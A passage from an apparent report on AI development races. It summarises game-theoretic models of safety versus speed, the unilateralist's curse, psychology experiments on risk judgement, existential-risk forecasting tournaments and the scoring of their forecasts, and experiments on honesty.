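In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities raises it too. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones compensate by taking fewer precautions. At an enmity of 1, a team with capability c competing in a field of n teams chooses a safety level of c/n. The most capable team possible is then as careful as it would be if no team knew any capabilities, and every other team is less careful.

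When every team knows all the capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between the top two. The leader always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If it chose any more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. On average, two teams are a third apart and the top two of five are a sixth apart, which gives the risks of 67% and 83% in the table.

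More teams mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In Armstrong's model, a team always prefers winning to a disaster, and a rival's victory is at worst as bad as a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, asked when companies would race for something they expect to do more harm than good, even to themselves. Each company in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for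 the company that achieves it.

A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it safely and nothing to the loser, that a catastrophe is a loss of 200 for every company, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. A company that builds AGI then expects 60 − 80 = −20. If its rival builds it, the company expects −80, because it suffers the catastrophe too. A company that is sure its rival will race therefore expects −80 if it stays out and −50 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so it joins. If the rival stayed out, the company would stay out too, because 0 is better than −20.

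Competitive pressure may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says companies may support industry-wide rules because the rules would relieve this pressure on all of them, not necessarily out of public spirit. A leader in this position could be telling the truth about both the danger and the reason for continuing.

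The model also complicates the popular proposal to limit companies' computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few companies they make a catastrophe less likely, because the companies spend some of them on safety. When there are many companies, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Merging companies or starting a cautious public project could therefore help in some conditions where taking resources away would not.

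### When one company's commitment slows the others

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that a company can sometimes make the race safer by committing itself to a slower pace. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and every company can end up better off. But the rivals know that once they have slowed down, the company would gain by speeding up again. It could make its commitment credible by signing a contract to forfeit a large deposit if it broke its word, or by giving up the chips it would need to race.

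How much this achieves is in dispute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three companies during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating the programming behind AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would wipe out all three companies.

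| Conditions in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule for three companies, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for three companies, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

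The 18 months and the 75% risk for three companies are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates of the real danger. The differences between the rows are more informative. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates but receives all the commercial advantage. Removing the commercial contest alone would lower the risk from 75% to 12%. Making each company count the full danger of its own research, while leaving the contest in place, would lower it only to 33%.

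When one company in this model adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less protection than from a rule that binds everyone. How rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what a company keeps if it survives without winning. Two remaining rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times that amount, and three remaining rivals only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. One company's slowdown improves its rivals' odds of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also give them more reason to chase the prize.

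Extra safety work also achieves less than one might expect if nothing limits the speed of development. In Gan's model, when every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies raced harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to about 54%. By this reasoning, an agreement on audits, such as the White House accord of September 2026, could make development safer without slowing it.

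A company can also make its promise conditional, and slow down only as long as its rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when that can work for two profit-maximising companies without any government. The companies choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as their models move further ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is the only outcome they can sustain. If it is intermediate, they may settle into either racing or a safe pace. If it is high, unrestrained racing is not an equilibrium, because even a company whose rival never slows down gains by pausing for a while.

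In the intermediate range, each company keeps to the safe pace because the other threatens to race if it doesn't. The threat is credible because racing is in a company's interest when its rival races. A company that slows down alone may lose. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing at once, so a rational leader races even though the gain is tiny.

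### What rivals can see

A conditional promise works only if each company can tell what the other is doing. AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret for months. In the same model, Fudenberg and Koh found that the longer racing goes undetected, the harder it is to sustain a safe pace at intermediate levels of danger, because a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. They suggest that one way to detect racing sooner is to use embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside a company.

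This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in his model choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close behind can only frighten or tempt them into taking fewer, and they cannot respond to what the rival does next. When companies can keep adjusting, they can use the same information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. An evaluator might avoid some of the harm Armstrong describes by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable its models are.

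Transparency has a drawback even when companies can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin*, two companies decide when to stop for good. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If the news travels slowly, both may continue until disaster. Each company may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both companies are rational. When it is moderate, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, but even faster news makes stopping first worthwhile again.

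### Voluntary promises with penalties

In the models so far, companies calculate their best choice in advance. Evolutionary models make the weaker assumption that players try out strategies and tend to copy those who have done well. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used such a model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* to study what happens when developers can choose whether to bind themselves to safety commitments.

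In one model, two teams race for a prize. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions, while an unsafe team moves at a higher speed, v, and pays nothing extra. An unsafe team that wins loses everything with probability r. If the prize is large enough for the running costs not to matter, two unsafe teams do better on average than two safe ones when r is below 1 − 1/v. But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe prefers to be unsafe until r reaches 1 − 1/(3v). When r is between these two thresholds, teams drift towards unsafe development although they would all do better with safe development.

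If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, this conflict arises whenever the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players learn to be safe without help. Regulators may not know how large the risk is, and if it is below 33%, punishing everyone who takes risks would hold back useful innovation.

Han and his colleagues therefore let teams promise each other to be safe, with penalties for breaking the promise. A team that refuses to promise can take risks without being punished, but teams that have promised will not stay safe when they compete against it. Some teams promise and cheat, and others keep their promises but let someone else punish the cheats. Promises were not enough without enforcement, but when the other team or an outside institution penalized cheats, the scheme produced more safety in the conflict zone than punishment alone and did not suppress useful risks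 elsewhere.

The model is hard to apply to the worst dangers of AI because a disaster in it harms only the team that took the risk. If a disaster could kill outsiders, the freedom to refuse the promise would be much harder to defend, since the least careful company would be most likely to refuse.

### The unilateralist's curse

The actors in the models above all know the odds and mostly care about themselves. The unilateralist's curse can produce bad outcomes even when everyone wants only what is best for the world and makes honest, unbiased mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which several people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's value to the world and acts if the estimate is positive.

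If the step's true value is −1 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the step is good. With five people, the chance that none makes this mistake is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that someone acts is 58%.

| Well-meaning people able to act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
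| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The average of the estimates would become more accurate as the group grew, but the outcome does not depend on the average. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and became the country's most notorious pest.

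The curse also works in reverse, when one person can veto something that everyone else rightly thinks is good.

People can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, voting, or leaving the decision to one body. Even without talking to each other, each person can consider what it would imply if nobody else favoured the step, and require a higher estimate of its value before acting. If good and bad opportunities are equally common in the model, each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1. This rule lowers the chance that someone takes a step with a value of −1 from 50% to 9%, while a step with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

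*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the curse's proponents concede that history does not bear out their advice to conform. If most opportunities are good, or mistakes are easy to undo, independent actors may do the world more good than harm. The case for deferring to the group is stronger when a single mistake could be irreversible. It is weaker when people tend to make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one flawed study, the chance that someone acted would fall from 58% to close to 16%.

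### Which assumptions fit AI

Every race model here depends on a conflict between safety and speed. In AI, the two conflict only partly, because some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. But customers gain little from a six-week test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the conflict probably does exist for the rarest and worst dangers.

The assumption that the winner takes most of the prize is more doubtful. Several companies now sell similar models, and customers can switch when a better one appears. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49% if the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early. But a small lead could become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. And a company that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will race just as hard as if it were right.

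These models also apply to company leaders who aren't selfish. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies could more easily slow down together if they counted the harm to society as well as to themselves. Yet concern for society can increase what Armstrong calls enmity. A leader who sincerely believes that her rivals would misuse a powerful AI, or build it carelessly, will see their victory as a disaster and accept more risk to prevent it. If the leaders of five companies all believe this about each other, their concern for society makes the race more dangerous.

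Most of the models also treat the players as equals who agree about the danger. But one leader may put the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 20%. If both think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second has no reason to trust him. An agreement would need penalties, even though the second leader would have kept it without any. And if leaders systematically underestimate the danger, they may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when their real interests make the situation a stag hunt.

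## Experiments and forecasting records on judging new risks

In the models of competition, leaders who underestimate a danger may race when mutual restraint would serve them better. Psychologists can partly answer how often people make that mistake, because they have run experiments on judgement under uncertainty since the early 1970s. Forecasters have also made many predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed for others to score the predictions.

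In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had long warned about AI, applied this psychology to catastrophes in the chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He described more than a dozen biases that could lead people to misjudge threats to humanity. He also cautioned that people who learn about biases can use that knowledge to dismiss whatever they don't want to hear. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) extended his list in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* and reviewed ways to reduce each bias.

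### Large numbers and small chances

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets over oil ponds to keep migrating birds from drowning. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by only a tenth. Psychologists call this error scope neglect.

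Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so both losses may have seemed negligible. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that in most of them people offered more to save more. But the extra amount is often far out of proportion to the extra benefit, and Davies and Roy-Stang cite similar results for human lives.

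Scope neglect could make a leader accept more risk in a race. In the model of two countries building superintelligence, if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a leader who weighs the two correctly would prefer a mutual pause once the risk of disaster passes 1%. If the disaster feels only nine times as bad, the leader would not prefer a pause until the risk passes 10%.

People also underestimate how quickly small chances add up. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let participants choose between two bets. They had a 48% chance of winning if they bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red. They had a 52% chance if they bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which only 10% were red. They consistently chose the bet with the 48% chance. Yudkowsky argued that human extinction resembles drawing at least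 one red marble, because any one of many causes would be enough.

Most people are also too sure of their estimates. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students to answer factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure were right. About 43% of the true answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini found similar overconfidence among readers who gave ranges they were 90% sure of for how AI would perform by 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could turn out to be right.

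### Entering a race and staying in it

Overconfidence can also bring too many competitors into a race. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this in 1999 with groups of 12 to 16 people, who each decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so the entrants lost money overall if more than five of them failed. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on how well participants would later do on a quiz or puzzles.

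More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was strongest among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, and entrants in those rounds lost money on average. Many expected so many people to enter that the average entrant would lose money, but thought that they themselves would win. They apparently forgot that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good.

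Don Moore and Daylian Cain found in 2007 that the error reverses when the task is hard. People rushed into contests with easy quizzes and stayed out of contests with difficult ones, because they overlooked that everyone else would find the quiz just as easy or difficult. The founders of AI companies have chosen to enter, like Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers, even though the difficulty of building a powerful AI safely might lead one to expect too few entrants. Some of them may be more careful than their rivals, but they cannot all be the most careful.

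People may find it hard to stop a venture once they have started it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students played the financial vice-president of a company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment.

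Replication studies are mixed but mostly support the finding that people tend to invest more in a failing project if they are responsible for it. J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues found little sign of this escalation in seven comparisons published in 1993, but Dustin Sleesman and his colleagues did find it when they pooled decades of research in 2012.

Staw also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, following 132 Californian banks for nine years with Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput. They found that banks were quicker to recognise bad loans after their senior managers had changed. The new managers may have seen the loans more clearly, or may have wanted to blame the losses on their predecessors. Either way, someone who did not start a project may be better placed to end it.

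### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in 1990. She argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memories and the evidence for support, but can believe it only if they find a justification that seems reasonable. In one of her experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who were not at risk according to the article, coffee drinking made no such difference.

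If motivated reasoning needs a plausible justification, it should do the most damage where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for the worst dangers of AI. Cleverer people might also be better at finding justifications. Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this idea with 1,111 American adults, some of whom saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not. The cream seems to work if you look only at the largest number, but 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. Most participants got this wrong, and those who were good with numbers did best.

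Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime in American cities. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points for people who were poor with numbers and 45 points for those who were good with them, so skill seemed to make the partisan error worse.

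That last finding has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not clearly reproduce it, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The partisan gap itself is more robust, but it may not come from wishful thinking, since someone who has read ten studies pointing one way has good reason to doubt an eleventh that points the other way. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that brilliant engineers are either more or less prone to self-deception than other people.

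### Sensible shortcuts and excessive fear

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that his colleagues are too quick to find biases. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounded like a feminist, and 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig found that far fewer people make this mistake when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. Many of the original participants may have understood "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

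Gigerenzer also holds that simple rules of thumb can beat elaborate calculation when data are scarce and the future is uncertain. This is a good defence of shortcuts that people have been able to test against experience, but a weaker one for rare catastrophes, because a rule such as "the last five models were harmless, so this one will be too" predicts correctly until the first harmful model.

Gigerenzer has also studied the harm excessive fear can do. Many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, several times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Vivid events can frighten people away from the safer option. Human extinction may seem unlikely because nobody remembers one, but almost everyone has seen a film about murderous robots, so Davies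 and Roy-Stang expect biases to cause both complacency and alarm about AI. Someone who has spent a career warning that AI is dangerous may find that belief as hard to give up as a company founder would find it to accept.

### What reduces the errors

Paying people for right answers and letting them confer can both reduce this mistake. Davies and Roy-Stang describe a later version of the Linda experiment in which 58% of participants made the mistake when they answered alone and unpaid. That share fell to 33% with a small reward for the right answer, to 34% when participants could consult one other person, and to 17% when they could consult two.

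Those results may not apply to a company's decision about a dangerous model. The Linda problem has a right answer, which one person can explain to another, and the experimenters paid participants for accuracy. An AI company's staff may earn more if the company releases the model, and if they misjudge a rare danger, years may pass before anyone can prove the mistake.

Expertise improves some judgments but doesn't prevent every error. Weather forecasters give very reliable probabilities for rain, partly because they find out the next day whether they were right. But experts rely too heavily on the first number they hear, an error called anchoring, even when they know about it. Financial traders who overestimate their control over events tend to perform worse. Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that stress and competition strengthen this illusion of control, so AI developers racing each other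 may be especially prone to it.

Some remedies have experimental support:

- People who list reasons why an initial number might be irrelevant rely on it less.
- People who write down their reasoning in advance are less inclined to believe afterwards that they knew the outcome all along.
- Planners can estimate how long a project will take from the records of at least five similar ones.

Davies and Roy-Stang also suggest excluding people with conflicts of interest from decisions and settling in advance what a company will do if a model shows a dangerous ability.

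Other errors are harder to correct. In one experiment, 72% of participants chose a treatment that would save 200 of 600 patients, but only 22% chose it when the researchers described the same treatment as one in which 400 would die. Davies and Roy-Stang found no remedy for this effect. In a study of financial decisions, warning people about following the crowd did not stop them from doing so. Davies and Roy-Stang call for field tests inside AI companies to find out whether methods that work on volunteers also work under deadlines and pressure from investors.

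### From superforecasters to the end of the world

Forecasting tournaments give forecasters the quick, unambiguous feedback that most leaders lack. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year contest that an American intelligence agency had set up to improve geopolitical predictions. They picked the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the teams beat the agency's own analysts, and a forecaster's willingness to change their mind predicted success better than expertise did. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) adds that group debate helped, but that the research found no single method that works everywhere.

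*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that tournament questions are much tidier than real decisions. The questions also usually concern the next year or two. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to studying human extinction, because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find.

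The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, tried to adapt the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics predicted how likely various disasters were. They first answered alone, then discussed their answers within their own group, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. They then joined mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. The organisers paid prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

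A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. They come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director.

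| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% (nuclear experts) |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups agreed about asteroids, for which there are millions of years of evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* found that on other risks too, both groups used past data sensibly where it existed and disagreed with each other about things that had never happened.

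After months of debate, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause extinction. The experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still eight times as high, and Karger thought that news during those months might explain part of the change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views once they no longer expected embarrassing feedback. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

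The tournament's format may also be to blame. Participants mostly argued through written comments spread over 59 questions, and the superforecaster Peter McCluskey noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* objected that other forecasters with excellent records give much higher estimates of the danger.

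A follow-up project addressed some of these complaints. Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They came to understand each other's arguments but hardly moved. Even the most informative event they could identify before 2030 would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. But much of their disagreement was about timing. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics a 30% chance.

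Estimates of very small risks are also easy to shift. Members of the public first gave a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. After they saw a list of rare events with their probabilities, their median answer fell to one in 30 million. When the list left out the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on it. Nobody has repeated this test on the experts and superforecasters, who may be less easily swayed.

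This disagreement can reverse a decision. If the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are used as rough estimates of the risk in the two-country model, they fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold. The countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma if the superforecasters are right and in a stag hunt if the AI experts are. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best available source on biological catastrophes, but the paper's results also depend heavily on which group one believes. Karger advises checking whether a policy makes sense on both groups' numbers, and being much less confident in it if it does not.

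### Scoring the forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with the answers to the 38 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

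Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, though combining many people's forecasts made them considerably more accurate. The people who did best on these questions were about as worried about extinction as the rest, so the scores don't show which group's view of that risk to believe.

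In the most recent scoring, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

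| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
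| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still far too low. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

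Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, and some expected faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey about the end of 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were fairly close. The forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clearest miss was a cybersecurity test, on which AI scored 20 points higher than forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, underestimated revenue, but Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

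Todd chose which predictions to examine, and the timing favours bold forecasts, because a forecast of upheaval by 2030 cannot fail yet, while a forecast that AI will stay weak can fail within months. Still, company leaders were closer to the truth about the speed of AI progress than people with nothing to sell. This counts against the common suspicion that they exaggerate it because they profit when investors believe that AI is advancing quickly. Their record on speed is little evidence of how well they judge danger, where they have a financial interest in reassuring people.

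If almost everyone underestimates how fast AI improves, even sincere safety plans will tend to arrive late. A company that expects a dangerous ability in 2030 may schedule its safeguards for 2029 but need them in 2027. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives a small example of such an underestimate. It listed playing *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old among the things AI would probably not manage that year, but by June Anthropic's models had completed two of the games.

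AI may become a source of outside judgement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters predicted, at the median, that AI would beat top human forecasters on a standard test by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores used for comparison date from 2024. A regulator could still ask such models for a cheap second opinion on a company's forecasts, though they would have no more of a track record than human forecasters on questions about extinction.

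## Experiments on honesty and keeping promises

A company leader who judges a danger correctly may still lie about it, or promise a safety test and then skip it. Experiments over the past two decades have shown that people are more honest than economists long assumed, but that their honesty varies a great deal with the circumstances. Economists had expected people to lie whenever they would benefit and no one could catch them.

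### Lies that no one can detect

Lying is hard to study, because people who think a researcher might catch them have a reason to tell the truth. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, avoided this problem by having students in Zurich roll a die in private and type in the result. The students received as many Swiss francs as the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed in another room and never learned what anyone had rolled. But a fair die shows each number about a sixth of the time, so they could tell from the whole group's reports how much lying took place, though not who lied.

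Of the 389 students who took part for the first time, only 6.4% reported a six, though about 16.7% must have rolled one. Assuming that nobody lied to lose money, the students who reported a six were honest. Honest people roll a six a sixth of the time, so about 39% of all the students were honest (six times 6.4%). Another 35% claimed the top prize of five francs. Allowing for those who really rolled a five, at most 22% of the students would have claimed the maximum whatever they rolled. Others told smaller lies. About 27% claimed four francs, perhaps because a four looked less suspicious than a five.

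Some students might have claimed less than the maximum because they did not want to look greedy. To test this, the researchers let 34 students take any amount up to five francs without rolling a die, and 85% took all five. Most of the restraint in the main experiment therefore came from a reluctance to lie. Claims changed little when the researchers tripled the stakes, or when sealed envelopes kept them from learning even what each student had claimed.

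Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used this method or a similar one, such as tossing a coin in private. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top prize of $1, completely honest people would earn 50 cents on average, and people who lied to get as much as possible would earn $1. Participants earned 62 cents on average.

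Even so, one dishonest actor may be enough to cause a disaster. If 22% of people like the Zurich students lied as much as they could, and the leaders of five AI companies were a random sample of such people, the chance that at least one of the five would lie that much would be 71%. This is only an illustration, because 22% is an upper limit and company leaders are not chosen at random.

### Lost wallets

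Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested people who, unlike participants in a die-roll experiment, did not know that researchers were studying them. Their assistants handed 17,303 "lost" wallets to employees at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistants said they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry, then left. The wallets were transparent cases containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's e-mail address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local money.

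Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The pattern held in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15, the share rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. When the researchers collected a sample of the wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money.

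Security cameras and bystanders did not explain the difference, so fear of punishment was probably not the main reason. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner also played a part. When two wallets held the same amount of money, employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report the one that also held a key, which was valuable only to the owner.

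Most people did not foresee these results. On average, members of the public predicted that Americans would report 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of those with $94.15. Academic economists predicted 69% and 66%. Only 18% of the members of the public and 29% of the economists correctly expected people to report wallets more often when they held more money. Such pessimism can do harm in a stag hunt, because a leader who underestimates a rival's honesty may race against someone who would have kept an agreement.

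The study has limits as a measure of honesty. Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, but an employee who sends no e-mail may still be keeping the wallet for its owner. When other researchers repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities, employees kept more than three-quarters of the wallets safe, although far fewer sent an e-mail. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, suggests that the assistants may also have encouraged honesty by appearing to hand in money they had found. And the employees were dealing with a named person who had lost a key, whereas a careless AI release might harm strangers whom nobody can identify in advance.

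### What makes people less honest

In a study published in 2023, Christoph Huber and his colleagues asked 45 research teams each to design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally, then ran all the designs with about 18,000 participants. Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect varied widely between designs. Competition of this kind seems to have little effect on people's morals, while the much larger effects in race models come from the incentives.

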